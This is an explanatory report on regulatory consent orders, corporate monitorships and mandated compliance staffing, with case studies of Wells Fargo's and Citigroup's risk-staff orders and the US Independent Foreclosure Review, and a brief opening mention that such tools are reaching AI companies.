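# Consent orders, independent monitors and mandated safety staffing for AI companies

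## What consent orders, monitors and staffing mandates are

A consent order is a binding order that a regulator issues with the company's agreement, usually without any admission of wrongdoing. The company stays in business but has to change how it operates, and often whom it employs. A staffing mandate requires it to employ specified kinds of safety or compliance staff. A monitorship requires it to let in an outside person or firm, the monitor, who checks its compliance for a fixed term and reports to an authority or a court. The company generally pays for the monitor. Most of the experience with these tools comes from banks, car makers, aircraft makers and consumer technology companies. They are now reaching AI developers, including OpenAI, which California has sued.

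### How an order comes about

An order usually begins with an inspection, a complaint or a scandal. The authority investigates and, if it decides it has a case, chooses whether to litigate or settle. American bank regulators have had a set procedure since 1966. They serve the bank with a notice of charges, hold a hearing and, if a violation or an unsafe practice is proved, order the bank to stop and to repair the damage. Under the 1966 Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a savings association that sent nobody to its hearing counted as having consented to the order. Today most companies that consent do so deliberately, by signing the order and giving up the hearing.

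The government and the company first negotiate the terms, normally without anyone else involved. *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?* (Ford and Hess, 2009) drew on interviews with monitors, regulators and compliance consultants. Only one interviewee knew of a case where prosecutors had considered inviting a major shareholder, and the prosecutors decided against it. The government has the stronger bargaining position because a criminal conviction can put a company out of business, and a company that haggles may look unrepentant. The terms are not always closely tailored to the case. For example, one regulator periodically imposed boilerplate terms in smaller matters instead of investigating formally.

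Whether the company admits anything depends on which agency it settles with. Ford and Hess found that the Justice Department usually obtains an admission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock markets, usually does not. Still, for 54 years the SEC refused to settle with parties who kept publicly denying its allegations. It rescinded that policy in May 2026, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

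After both sides sign, the company typically writes a corrective action plan, with dates, for each failing. An overseer tests the work and reports on it. A bank regulator's order generally stays in force until the regulator is satisfied and terminates it, which can take many years. A prosecutor's agreement has a fixed term, and the prosecutor can extend it or declare a breach.

### Four legal instruments

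The same promise, such as hiring a chief safety officer, can appear in four different documents. The document determines who can punish the company for breaking it.

| Instrument | Who makes it | The court's part | If the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent order | A regulator and the company | None, unless the regulator goes to court to enforce it | The regulator can levy fines or seek a court's help |
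| Consent judgment, also called a consent decree | The two sides of a lawsuit | A judge enters the settlement as the court's own judgment | The judge can hold the company in contempt |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors and the company | Prosecutors file a criminal charge, but the judge has little say over the terms | Prosecutors can pursue the charge |
| Non-prosecution agreement | Prosecutors and the company | None | Prosecutors can bring the charge they had held back |

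A deferred prosecution agreement from July 2026 is fairly typical. A US agricultural supply company had allegedly directed customs brokers to bribe Mexican officials so that its goods could skip border inspections. According to A&O Shearman's *DOJ And Agricultural Company Enter $10 Million Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2026), the company will pay a penalty of $9,769,521, forfeit another $414,351 and remain under the agreement for three years. If it meets the conditions, prosecutors will drop the charge. None of the four instruments has to include a monitor, and Boeing settled a criminal case without one.

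### The power to order hiring

Two statutes let American regulators tell a private bank whom to employ. One of them, section 1818 of title 12 of the United States Code, covers banks that break the law or follow unsafe practices. Under subsection (b)(6), a federal banking agency can require such a bank to compensate people, limit its growth, sell a loan or asset, cancel contracts, "employ qualified officers or employees" whom the agency may insist on approving, or take any other action the agency thinks appropriate (reproduced in Davis Polk, 2023). The hiring clause doesn't specify how many people the bank must hire, what powers they have or what budget they get, so the agency has to settle all of that in the order.

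Section 1831o, published on the government site govinfo, sorts banks by their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The categories run from "well capitalized" to critically undercapitalised. Once a bank is significantly undercapitalised, its regulator must take at least one measure from a list. The regulator can order a new election of the board, dismiss directors and senior executives, or require the bank to hire qualified senior executives, again subject to approval. It can dismiss only those who had held office for more than 180 days when the bank became undercapitalised, which protects people recently brought in to rescue the bank. Congress later wrote near-identical terms for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two housing-finance companies, into *12 USC 4616* (OpenJurist).

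The two statutes differ in how much discretion they give the agency. Under section 1818, the agency has to judge that conduct was unlawful or unsafe, and it can decide to do nothing. Section 1831o requires the agency to act when a bank's capital falls below a set level.

Hiring orders fall in the middle of a range of enforcement actions that increase in severity. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, distinguished informal actions from formal ones in *PPM 5310-3* (2011), an enforcement policy it has since replaced. Informal actions, such as a bank's written commitment or a memorandum of understanding, are close to warnings. Formal orders under section 1818 come next, and these can require a bank to hire. Harsher measures restrict a bank's activities or growth, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo. The most severe measures halt the business.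 The government can suspend deposit insurance, and it normally has to close or take over a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days, though the FDIC's *Formal and Informal Enforcement Actions Manual* (2022) also covers when regulators can delay. A hiring order therefore reflects a regulator's judgement that the bank is worth saving and that its present staff need help to save it.

### Five ways to write a staffing mandate

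An authority can define the staff it wants by post, qualification, number, powers or budget, and many orders mix these. The simplest way is to name a post. The 2001 agreement that let the food company Aurora Foods avoid prosecution called for a compliance officer and a new independent director on its audit committee. Section 1818 defines staff by qualification. Mandates by number are more familiar from hospitals. California, for example, limits how many patients one nurse may care for. A budget mandate sets a minimum spend or, more loosely, requires "adequate resources".

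Authority is harder to define. It covers whom the safety officer reports to, what information the officer receives, and whether the officer can stop a product or a deal. The drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb signed a deferred prosecution agreement after staff committed fraud to meet sales targets. The agreement required its chief executive and finance chief to report certain transactions to the chief compliance officer as well as to the board and the monitor. This gave the compliance officer information from the company's top executives, but no power to veto their decisions.

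An inspector can quickly count staff and add up spending, but learns little from either about whether anyone listens to the people hired. Their authority probably matters most to a company's conduct, but an outsider will struggle to verify it without watching real decisions.

### What monitors can and cannot do

An overseer's title doesn't reliably show what powers they have. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Monitoring Law Enforcement Consent Decrees*, a guide written for police cases, uses "monitor" for anyone who checks compliance with a settlement, whether their formal title is auditor, consultant or trustee. Narrower definitions are more useful for companies. An assessor or independent auditor tests listed terms at intervals, and a compliance consultant mostly advises. A monitor has a broader role and a continuing presence.

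Ford and Hess placed overseers on a scale of four roles. The Advisor recommends a compliance programme and little more. The Auditor checks that the company is doing what it says it is doing. The Associate does that too, and works alongside managers to find out why the misconduct happened. The Autocrat can give orders. Richard Breeden, the monitor at the telecoms company WorldCom after its accounting fraud, wrote a 147-page plan for governing the company, helped choose and remove directors, and helped decide who would buy it. Few monitors have nearly as much power. A typical monitor spends 18 to 36 months reviewing the compliance programme, recommending changes, checking whether the company has made them and reporting to the government.

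A monitor can normally make recommendations but can't enforce them. Two of the agreements that Ford and Hess read also barred the monitor from separately investigating past violations, so the monitor had to rely on the company's account of what had gone wrong. Managers also have a reason not to tell a monitor about the worst problems, because those conversations lack the legal privilege that protects conversations with a lawyer.

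Since 2025 the US Justice Department has tightened the limits further. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) instructed prosecutors to cap monitors' hourly rates, approve their budgets in advance and meet with the monitor and the company together at least twice a year. It also treats a monitor as unnecessary where an existing regulator can do the job, and relies on company leaders to certify, under penalty of law, that their compliance programme works. Two years earlier, the department had told prosecutors to apply no presumption for or against monitors (Jenner & Block, *Client Alert*).

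The effect was quick. The Justice Department's Fraud Section closed twelve corporate cases in 2025 by plea, agreement or formal decision not to charge, according to JD Supra's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year in Review*. Tonolli, a lawyer at the firm Cahill, found that none of them came with a monitor. Under a department-wide policy of March 2026, companies that report themselves and cooperate fully will not get a monitor, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* adds that most companies that cooperate but narrowly miss the self-reporting terms also avoid one.

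### Paper compliance

A persistent worry about all these arrangements is paper compliance, where a company satisfies an order's wording with policies, reports and staff positions but continues the conduct that led to the order.

The best-known legal account of how this happens is Kimberly Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). American law goes easier on a company that has an "effective" compliance programme, but courts and regulators have great difficulty observing effectiveness, especially after the event. They can observe a code of conduct, a training course and an officer with a title, all of which a company can copy without giving up the profitable misconduct. Managers may favour the arrangement even when the company as a whole loses by it, since they enjoy the gains and shareholders bear most of the penalty. Krawiec predicted too little deterrence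 and heavy spending on programmes that may not work, some of it by honest companies afraid of looking lax.

Krawiec objects to a legal rule that rewards companies for simply having a compliance programme, but does not claim that such programmes are useless or that most managers are cynics. An order with a competent monitor differs, at least on paper, because it puts someone inside the company who can see what a judge cannot. Whether Krawiec's objection also applies to such an order depends on how much the monitor actually sees.

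The sociologist Lauren Edelman had reached a related conclusion in 1992 from a survey of 346 American organisations. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left vague what an employer had to do about it. Employers responded by creating visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices and written rules. Over time those structures came to define what compliance meant, which can happen without anyone lying. An order for "adequate" safety staff carries the same risk, because it leaves the company to decide what adequate means.

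Ford and Hess argue that a monitor can do better. Companies lose interest in reform once a crisis passes, and an outsider with a timetable and somebody to report to keeps the work going. They think the Associate role offers the best chance of lasting change. But the evidence from their own interviews is mostly against this. The company wants a monitorship just rigorous enough to satisfy the government, the monitor may want another appointment, and the prosecutor wants to close the file. As a result, monitors tend to end up checking procedures. In a 2011 follow-up, Ford and Hess again attributed much of this lack of ambition to the setting in which prosecutors and monitors work. A monitorship at the software company Computer Associates appeared to succeed, but it is hard to tell how much the monitor contributed because the company also replaced almost all its top managers.

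Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, is more sympathetic to monitors than Krawiec is to compliance programmes. But in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (2026), she reports that the limited research available suggests violations may fall while a monitor is present, and that the effect often fades afterwards. She suggests that mixed teams may be part of the remedy. Legal expertise is often essential, but where the failure was one of engineering or finance, the lawyers and former prosecutors who usually get the job may need colleagues who know the industry and how organisations behave. That seems right, though it doesn't address the incentives Ford and Hess describe.

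### Four questions to ask of any order

An order may be weak because its overseer sees little or settles for little. Four questions largely separate a serious order from one that is just for show: who chooses and pays the overseer, what standard the overseer applies, who reads the findings, and what happens when the company fails to comply.

Under the Justice Department's 2025 rules, the company nominates three to five candidates for monitor and names its favourite. Prosecutors interview them and can reject any or all, and the company must promise not to employ the monitor for two years after the job ends. Letting the company choose creates a conflict of interest, but letting the government choose has also caused problems. A US attorney picked John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, to monitor the medical device maker Zimmer. The monitorship cost between $28 million and $52 million, and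 the payment requests had a single line for services rendered, according to *Reimagining Corporate Monitorships* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A few years later, Zimmer was back under a monitor for bribing foreign officials.

The standard matters because a company can pass an easy test honestly. Prosecutors' guidance told them to look at a company's culture, but Ford and Hess found that the word almost never appeared in the agreements. Under most agreements, the test was whether the company had a suitable compliance programme and had carried out the recommended changes, and a company can do both while still breaking the law.

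Monitors' reports often stay secret. Supporters of publication say it adds another check on the company, while opponents say confidentiality encourages employees to speak frankly, according to Root Martinez's *Greater Transparency in Monitor Reports*. Root Martinez later proposed that the outcomes of monitorships be reported publicly, as described in Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023). Without such reporting, outsiders tend to learn that a monitorship failed only when the company is caught again.

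Bristol-Myers Squibb's monitorship ended on schedule in June 2007, although new wrongdoing had come to light during the term and had led to the chief executive losing his job. The monitor's final report praised an "outstanding global compliance program". That September the company agreed to pay more than $500 million over fraudulent pricing and marketing, some of which took place during the monitorship. The US attorney accepted the settlement partly because of the monitor's account of how much the compliance programme had improved.

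## Wells Fargo and Citigroup under orders to rebuild their risk staff

Dealings between a bank and its regulators usually stay as private as a monitor's reports, but Congress began investigating Wells Fargo in 2019 and obtained about 330,000 pages of records from the bank, its directors and its regulators. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee, used those records to describe how the bank tried, and for years failed, to rebuild its risk and compliance staff. The committee staff worked for the Democrats, and the committee had not formally adopted the report, but many of its most damaging passages quote the regulators' own letters.

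### The fake accounts and the warnings before them

Wells Fargo was then the fourth-largest bank in the United States, with $1.94 trillion in assets and about 260,000 employees. From 2011 to 2016 it rewarded branch staff for selling more products to existing customers. Thousands of employees met their targets by opening accounts and applying for credit cards without the customers' knowledge. The bank later estimated that 3.5 million accounts were unauthorised. These accounts produced only about $6.1 million in wrongful fees, so they mainly served to raise employees' sales figures.

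In September 2016 the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Los Angeles city attorney fined Wells Fargo a combined $185 million. The two federal agencies issued consent orders that each required the bank to hire an independent consultant to review its sales practices. The OCC's order also required a company-wide system for handling complaints.

By then regulators had spent years asking privately for better risk management. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which supervises the bank's parent company, rejected a risk plan in March 2014 because of "fundamental weaknesses" and approved a new version that December. A year later, nine months before the fake accounts became a national scandal, Fed officials wrote to the chief executive again. Compliance and two other risk departments had each developed a framework and documented their practices, yet highly visible breakdowns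 continued. The officials blamed "deeper culture and organizational structure issues that further documentation cannot solve".

The bank already had a group risk officer in its retail division and a chief auditor. The OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* later named both of them and three other former executives. A judge at the office that hears bank regulators' cases concluded that the risk officer had tried to keep material information from senior leaders, the board and federal regulators (OFIA, 2022). Adding more risk officers in the same position might have changed very little.

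### What the 2018 orders required

On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* announced that the bank would replace four directors within the year and that every current director had to sign the new order.

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) gave Wells Fargo's board 60 days to submit a plan to improve its oversight of the company. The plan had to explain how the board would ensure that the risk department had "the requisite stature, authority, and resources" and staff with "the appropriate level of expertise". Compliance and operational risk managers had to be independent of the businesses they checked, and to report separately to the chief risk officer and to the board or one of its committees. The order specified the staff's authority and qualifications but not their number or budget.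 It also required the board to make pay consistent with risk management, which addressed the cause of the fake accounts more directly than hiring could.

The order required the bank to hire "third party expert(s) acceptable to the Reserve Bank" for two reviews, and the Fed also had to accept the scope of each. The first review would examine the improvements to board oversight and risk management. The second would assess the "efficacy and sustainability" of the changes after they had become routine, which is a harder test than Ford and Hess found in most monitorship agreements. The bank had to send both sets of results to the Fed within 30 days, but the order did not require anyone to publish them.

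The Fed backed all this by limiting the bank's growth. The bank's total assets, averaged over two consecutive quarters, could not exceed their level at the end of 2017. The limit would stay until the Fed accepted the plans, the bank carried them out, and the first outside review satisfied the Fed. ThinkAdvisor (2025) called it an "unprecedented punishment". On the day of the order, Wells Fargo (2018) said it was confident of meeting the requirements.

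Two more orders followed in April 2018, over car loans and mortgages. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2018), Wells Fargo had charged hundreds of thousands of borrowers for car insurance they didn't need, typically at just over $1,000 a policy. The bank acknowledged that the extra cost could have contributed to defaults that ended in repossession for at least 27,000 customers. The CFPB fined the bank $1 billion but counted the $500 million it owed the OCC toward that amount.

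The OCC's *Consent Order* (2018) dealt with staffing most directly. Among the bank's failings it listed a failure to fill "mission-critical staffing positions" in compliance with people who had the necessary knowledge and skills. It gave the bank 60 days to produce a staffing assessment, which had to do the following:

- identify the skills that the compliance programme needed;
- identify any gaps among current staff;
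- explain how the bank would fill them.

A committee with a majority of outside directors then had to make sure managers corrected the gaps and the bank repeated the exercise at least once a year. The bank's internal auditors also had to assess each year whether their own compliance team had enough people and expertise.

The staffing assessment had to provide "adequate resources", but the bank could not decide alone what was adequate because it needed the OCC's written non-objection before going ahead. The OCC could also block the appointment of any director or senior executive, and it set itself no deadline for deciding. The CFPB required the same assessment and relied on the bank's internal auditors for progress reports, but it could order the bank to have an independent third party recheck its progress.

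### How the first plans failed

The Fed's deadline for the first plan was 3 April 2018. Almost two years later, when the House Financial Services Committee majority staff published their findings, Wells Fargo still had not submitted a plan the Fed would accept. The bank had not fully satisfied any of the five orders from 2016 and 2018.

On paper, Wells Fargo did what the OCC's 2016 order required when it created a Conduct Management Office in January 2017 to oversee customer complaints. But it put a senior manager from its wealth management division in charge, who had no apparent background in consumer compliance. Fed officials noted in April 2018 that they still didn't understand the choice. A senior compliance executive at the bank had signalled to them that the manager was wrong for the role, but that it was too late to do much about it. The manager retired in 2019. In April of that year,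 the bank postponed the completion of its complaints system to September 2021, five years after the order, and the OCC warned that further delay could bring penalties.

The bank also relied heavily on consultants. McKinsey helped set up the office that coordinated the response to the 2016 orders. The head of that office welcomed the idea of hiring a second firm, Promontory, because "we are really figuring this out as we go". In an internal memo of March 2018, OCC officials called the bank's use of an outside consultant a "tacit acknowledgment" that it lacked leaders or staff who could write an effective plan. Consultants can draft a good plan, but the bank needs its own people to carry it out after they leave.

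The House staff found that Wells Fargo withheld documents from the independent consultant who reviewed its sales practices under the 2016 orders. They also found that, until 2017, a bank policy allowed it to misuse legal privilege to hide documents from its regulators and its own board. Companies may conceal information from reviewers with a narrow job as well as from monitors.

In March 2019 Timothy Sloan, Wells Fargo's chief executive, told the House committee that the bank was "in compliance" with the customer compensation plans required by the 2018 orders. Immediately afterward, the OCC said publicly that it was still disappointed with the bank's performance. The next day the bank disclosed that its board had awarded Sloan $18.4 million for 2018, including a $2 million performance bonus. Sloan announced his resignation two weeks later. Elizabeth Duke, who chaired the parent company's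 board, and James Quigley, who chaired the bank's board, resigned in March 2020 after the House report came out, according to a House hearing record.

Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee wrote their own account of the same investigation and put more weight on the bank's structure. Wells Fargo showed "strong deference" to the heads of its separate businesses and told them to "run it like you own it". If that explanation is right, extra risk staff at headquarters could achieve little until they had the power to overrule those heads. The explanation fits the Fed's insistence on stature and independence.

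### How the orders ended

Charlie Scharf became chief executive of Wells Fargo in October 2019, and the bank began hiring on a large scale. By its own account, it eventually employed about 10,000 more people in risk and control work than in 2018 and spent about $2.5 billion more a year on it. No order had set either figure. The extra spending equaled more than a tenth of the $21.3 billion the bank earned in 2025.

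New failures came to light while this was under way. In September 2021 Wells Fargo confirmed that the OCC had taken action over its treatment of home-loan borrowers who had fallen behind. The OCC also imposed a penalty, partly for those failings and partly because the bank had made too little progress under the 2018 order, which had required it more than three years earlier to fill the gaps in its compliance staff. In December 2022 the CFPB ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts. Much of that conduct dated from before the 2018 orders, so it is weaker evidence against the new staff than the 2021 penalty is.

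In February 2025 the OCC terminated its 2018 compliance order. Wells Fargo (2025) counted this as the tenth order its regulators had closed since 2019. On 3 June the Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the growth limit, citing "substantial progress", but left the rest of its order in place. It ended the whole order on 5 March 2026, after the second outside review. The order had begun eight years earlier with a 60-day deadline, and the Federal Reserve (2026) said the work had "spanned nearly a decade".

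The regulators who read the outside reviews concluded that Wells Fargo's risk management now worked, and their conclusion carries some weight because they had repeatedly rejected the bank's earlier efforts. But outsiders can't check whether conduct improved, because the Fed's two announcements give no figures for complaints, customer harm or failed controls. The timing also calls for some caution. Wells Fargo shed seven enforcement actions in less than five months of 2025, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*, early in an administration that favoured lighter bank supervision. However, Michael Barr, a Fed governor appointed by the previous administration, also endorsed lifting the limit.

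### Separating the hiring from the growth limit

The staffing terms and the growth limit applied to the same bank over the same years, so the case can't show how much either achieved alone. The bank also changed its leaders in those years, and the Fed had ordered it to change how it paid people. Still, the sequence of events gives some clues.

From 2013 to 2017, regulators demanded better risk management from Wells Fargo without limiting its growth. The bank produced plans, frameworks and a new complaints office, but didn't change much. This suggests that regulators' private demands for competent staff don't accomplish much when a company loses little by stalling.

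During the first two years of the growth limit, the bank still could not write an acceptable plan, despite heavy financial pressure. The pressure may even have distracted its leaders. The House staff found that key people concentrated on getting the limit lifted instead of on the weaknesses behind it. A company in that position has a reason to submit plans quickly, even if they are weak. The Fed's repeated refusals mattered because they prevented the bank from getting the limit lifted with a weak plan.

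Lasting progress came after the bank replaced its chief executive and several directors. The growth limit was only part of the reason for that turnover, and public exposure probably contributed too. The Fed announced four directors' departures together with the limit, but Sloan left after a harsh congressional hearing and a public rebuke from the OCC, and Duke and Quigley left after the House report.

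Barr's explanation, quoted in *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (regreport.info, 2025), was "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision", with no mention of how many people were hired. As a former head of bank supervision at the Fed, Barr was not a neutral judge of how much supervision had helped, but the account fits the record. The bank needed more risk staff because the OCC had found essential jobs unfilled or badly filled, and the growth limit gave it a strong financial reason to pay for them. Those staff could then change things only if managers listened to them.

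In the nine months after the limit was lifted in June 2025, the bank still completed the second review and satisfied the Fed. This is only weak evidence that the improvements will last without pressure, because the bank had already done most of the work by June.

### Citigroup, without a growth limit

Regulators imposed a similar remedy on Citigroup but did not cap its size. In October 2020 the Fed and the OCC issued orders on its risk management, data and internal controls, and the OCC fined it $400 million. Butcher's *This could be good news for Citi people* quotes the OCC's finding that Citi lacked risk management, internal controls and data governance "commensurate with the bank's size, complexity, and risk profile". Citi's failings concerned the reliability of its own records more than abusive selling.

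Citi hired thousands of people for the repair work, Butcher reports. In 2024 Mark Mason, then the finance chief, said the bank was spending $250 million on the effort, including on new data specialists. In July 2024 regulators fined Citi another $136 million over data quality and risk controls, and the OCC also required a plan showing that the bank was putting enough resources into the work. The OCC lifted that requirement in December 2025.

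The 2020 orders remained in force in late 2026. Citi planned to give regulators an internal audit of its work by the first quarter of 2027, hoping they would then lift the orders, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. The Fed had required outside experts to review the work at Wells Fargo, but Citi's auditors are its own employees, which leaves more of the checking to the regulators. Lake (2026) reported in *Citi CEO Jane Fraser on the next phase of her turnaround* that Fraser considers the hardest work done.

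Citi is only a rough guide to what happens to a staffing order without a growth limit. Wells Fargo took eight years with a limit, and Citi was still not finished after six years without one. Citi was also under some pressure to finish, because the orders had weighed on its growth since 2020, according to Almazora (2026) in *Citi sees Q3 profit jump as wealth unit books record $38B*. Even skilled new staff can't quickly repair a large bank's data systems.

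In August 2026 Britain's sanctions regulator, OFSI, fined Citibank's London branch about £4.7 million (*Imposition of Monetary Penalty*, 2026), which casts some doubt on how complete the repair is. Most of the breaches happened between February and November 2022, when the American orders were already in force. OFSI attributed many of them to human error or to faults in systems and controls, including delays in reviewing alerts. It also accepted that the many new sanctions imposed after Russia invaded Ukraine had put the bank under severe strain. Citi had reported most of the breaches itself.

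The second episode is more troubling because it concerns the measurement of risk. Banks must hold capital in proportion to their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. In November it emerged that Citi's British securities unit had underestimated its risk-weighted assets by $35 billion. The unit had used an internal model without authorisation, according to International Business Times' *Citi Forced To Inject Capital After Underestimating Risky Assets By $35 Billion* (2026). Citi put more capital into the unit and said it had met the regulatory minimum throughout.

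By then Citi was already cutting jobs. Butcher reports, on anecdotal evidence, that many of the 2026 cuts fell on risk, compliance, fraud detection and regulatory reporting, the kinds of work the bank had hired for under the orders. In May its new finance chief, Gonzalo Luchetti, told investors costs would fall as the repair work neared its end. Butcher suggests the $35 billion error may make Citi more careful about whom it lets go. The Fed did not comment when Reuters asked about the error, so it is unclear whether the error will delay the end of the orders.

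## The foreclosure review and HSBC, where banks paid their own reviewers

Regulators had ordered Wells Fargo and Citigroup to hire outside reviewers once before. In 2010 it emerged that staff at several mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and foreclose on borrowers who fall behind, were signing foreclosure papers in bulk without checking them. Regulators inspected 14 of the largest servicers and found critical weaknesses. In April 2011 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and a third agency, since abolished, issued consent orders against all 14, including units of Wells Fargo and Citigroup. Each servicer had to hire an independent consultant to identify borrowers the servicer had financially harmed in 2009 and 2010 and to recommend compensation. The Fed later issued similar orders against two more companies. About 4.4 million borrowers were eligible for the Independent Foreclosure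 Review.

### How the review worked

Each servicer proposed and paid its own consultant. The regulators checked the consultant's independence and approved its contract. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Foreclosure Review* (2013) that seven consulting and accounting firms supplied the first 14 teams and that more than ten law firms advised them.

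Any eligible borrower could ask for a review, and more than 500,000 did. The consultants also selected files themselves. They had to check every file in three categories where the regulators expected many errors: bankruptcies, loans to active members of the military, and cases that a government agency had referred. For other groups of loans, such as those handled by a particular foreclosure law firm, they could check a sample and look further if they found errors. *Remarks by Thomas J. Curry* (Curry, 2013), a speech by the then head of the OCC, puts the initial sample at some 159,000 files.

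For each file, a reviewer asked whether the servicer could document who owned the loan, whether it had followed state and federal law, whether its fees were permissible, and whether it had sold the home while still considering easier loan terms. Consultants broke these into narrower test questions. One used about 2,600 and another used 16,000. A file could run to more than 2,000 pages, and a full review could take 50 hours.

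The orders had allowed 120 days for the entire review. Daniel Stipano, the OCC's deputy chief counsel, called that deadline "astounding" at the Senate Banking Committee hearing *Outsourcing Accountability?* (2013) and said the regulators had greatly underestimated the complexity of the task.

### What the consultants earned and what borrowers received

Two of the consulting firms had expected their work to bring in between $5 million and $8 million. By November 2012 the servicers had paid consultants about $2 billion, and no borrower had received compensation, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Safety and Soundness* (2013). At 11 servicers whose reviews ended soon afterwards, the consultants had finished about 14 percent of the planned file reviews, according to GAO's follow-up report, *Foreclosure Review* (2014).

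In January 2013 the regulators began to replace the reviews with cash payments. Fifteen of the 16 servicers eventually agreed to pay a total of $3.9 billion to about 4.4 million borrowers, an average of just under $900 each. They also promised $6 billion of help to prevent foreclosures, such as easier loan terms. The other servicer, OneWest, continued its review.

PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) reviewed four servicers and told the Senate subcommittee roughly how much three of them had paid it. Those payments are useful to compare with the cash each of the three then owed borrowers.

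| Servicer | Fees to PwC | Cash payments to borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank | $190 million | $80 million |
| Citibank | $175 million | $307 million |
| SunTrust | $60 million | $63 million |

As a group, borrowers may have done better from the settlement than they would have from a finished review. Consultants had found financial harm in 6.5 percent of the files completed by December 2012, and from that rate the OCC estimated payments of about $1.2 billion. GAO repeated the calculation with the highest rate at any one servicer, 23.9 percent, and got $3.7 billion, still slightly less than the servicers agreed to pay.

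The payments no longer depended on whether the servicer had harmed the borrower. Most servicers sorted borrowers into 11 categories using facts such as whether a borrower had asked for easier terms. Within a category, a family that had wrongly lost its home could get the same cheque as a family whose foreclosure was proper. The regulators never found out how many families had wrongly lost their homes. Most of the servicers that GAO interviewed expected to reach their share of the $6 billion of other help with the foreclosure-prevention work they were already doing, so this part of the settlement probably changed very little for them.

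### What was wrong with the design

GAO put much of the blame on the regulators' instructions, and its clearest example was sampling. The regulators told consultants to design samples that would give 95 percent confidence, to within 3 percentage points, but didn't say what error rate to expect, which affects how large a sample must be. Consultants assumed a rate of 3 percent in three of the 14 reviews, 10 percent in another three, and zero in the other eight, even though inspectors had already found the problems that led to the reviews.

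A consultant that expects no errors can use a small sample. If 3 percent of the files in a category were faulty, a random sample of 100 would contain no errors less than 5 percent of the time, so a clean sample is fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 3 percent. If the sample contains even one error, the consultant can't draw that conclusion and needs to do more work. Consultants that expected more errors drew larger samples, of around 370 files, and could tolerate a few. As a result, one consultant planned to investigate further after finding one error and another only after finding five. Two borrowers with the same complaint could have got different results depending on who serviced their loans, which the regulators had specifically wanted to avoid. The OCC's staff noticed the discrepancy only after they had approved the plans.

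The samples would also have been poor evidence about the industry. Only one of the 14 reviews used samples explicitly designed in a way that might give reliable error rates for particular states. The consultants also categorized loans differently, which made their results hard to combine. The regulators replied that they had designed the sampling to find harmed borrowers, not to measure error rates, but GAO thought it could have done both.

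The regulators also kept revising the instructions. They issued 29 joint pieces of guidance between May 2011 and October 2012, and some of the revisions caused delays. James Flanagan of PwC thought the review had two conflicting goals. Consultants had to record every error, including harmless ones, which slowed the search for borrowers who were owed money.

How the review was funded probably made all this worse. The regulators decided how much work the consultants did, but the servicers paid for it, so a more complicated test cost the regulators nothing. Stipano told the subcommittee that the amount paid to consultants had not driven the decision to end the review. Curry did cite cost and delay, but by then the servicers had spent nearly $2 billion.

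### How independent the consultants were

The OCC applied a fairly narrow test of independence. It mainly barred a consultant from reviewing its own earlier foreclosure work for the same servicer, and it relied on the consultant to disclose that work. One firm, Allonhill, did not disclose all of it, and the OCC removed the firm in May 2012. The Treasury Office of Inspector General credited the OCC for acting promptly, but found that it had done little testing of individual reviews to check that consultants were objective. The OCC defended its approach by saying that few firms were big enough for the job and that most of those had already worked for the large banks.

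Bank of America's independent foreclosure reviewer, the consulting firm Promontory, was also its adviser. The bank hired Promontory on the day of the consent order to advise on repairing its mortgage business, according to Bank of America's *Response to Consent Order No. 11-029-B-HC* (2012). The OCC published the bank's contract with Promontory for the foreclosure review. Bank employees later told reporters that they were analysing homeowners' claims themselves, not just fetching documents, according to ProPublica's *Is BofA’s Foreclosure Review Really Independent?*.

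Promontory's reviewers could see Bank of America's analysis while they worked. ProPublica's *Cheat Sheet BofA Supplied Default Answers for Independent Claims Reviewers* reports that the bank, Promontory and the OCC, when presented with the evidence, all at first denied that Promontory was using the analysis. The two companies later confirmed that they had changed the system in November 2012 to hide the bank's answers, but insisted that Promontory had always reached its own conclusions. That may be true, but a reviewer who can see the bank's answer from the start can easily copy it.

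The people involved disagreed about whom the consultants worked for. Konrad Alt of Promontory told the Senate Banking Committee that his firm worked for the regulator. A Federal Reserve lawyer told the committee that consultants under the Fed's orders work for the company that retained them. Senator Jack Reed said that letting banks choose their inspector "just does not work and will not work", and he wanted the agencies to hire consultants directly. Stipano answered that federal rules would require competitive bidding, which could delay the review so much that it might not yet have begun. But he conceded that the OCC would take a different approach if it had the choice again.

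The public learned little about how well the consultants performed. The OCC had formally warned one of the seven firms to improve its work, but Stipano would not name the firm to the senators because the OCC treats such information as confidential. Promontory, PwC and Deloitte, the three firms at the hearing, each said it had not received the warning.

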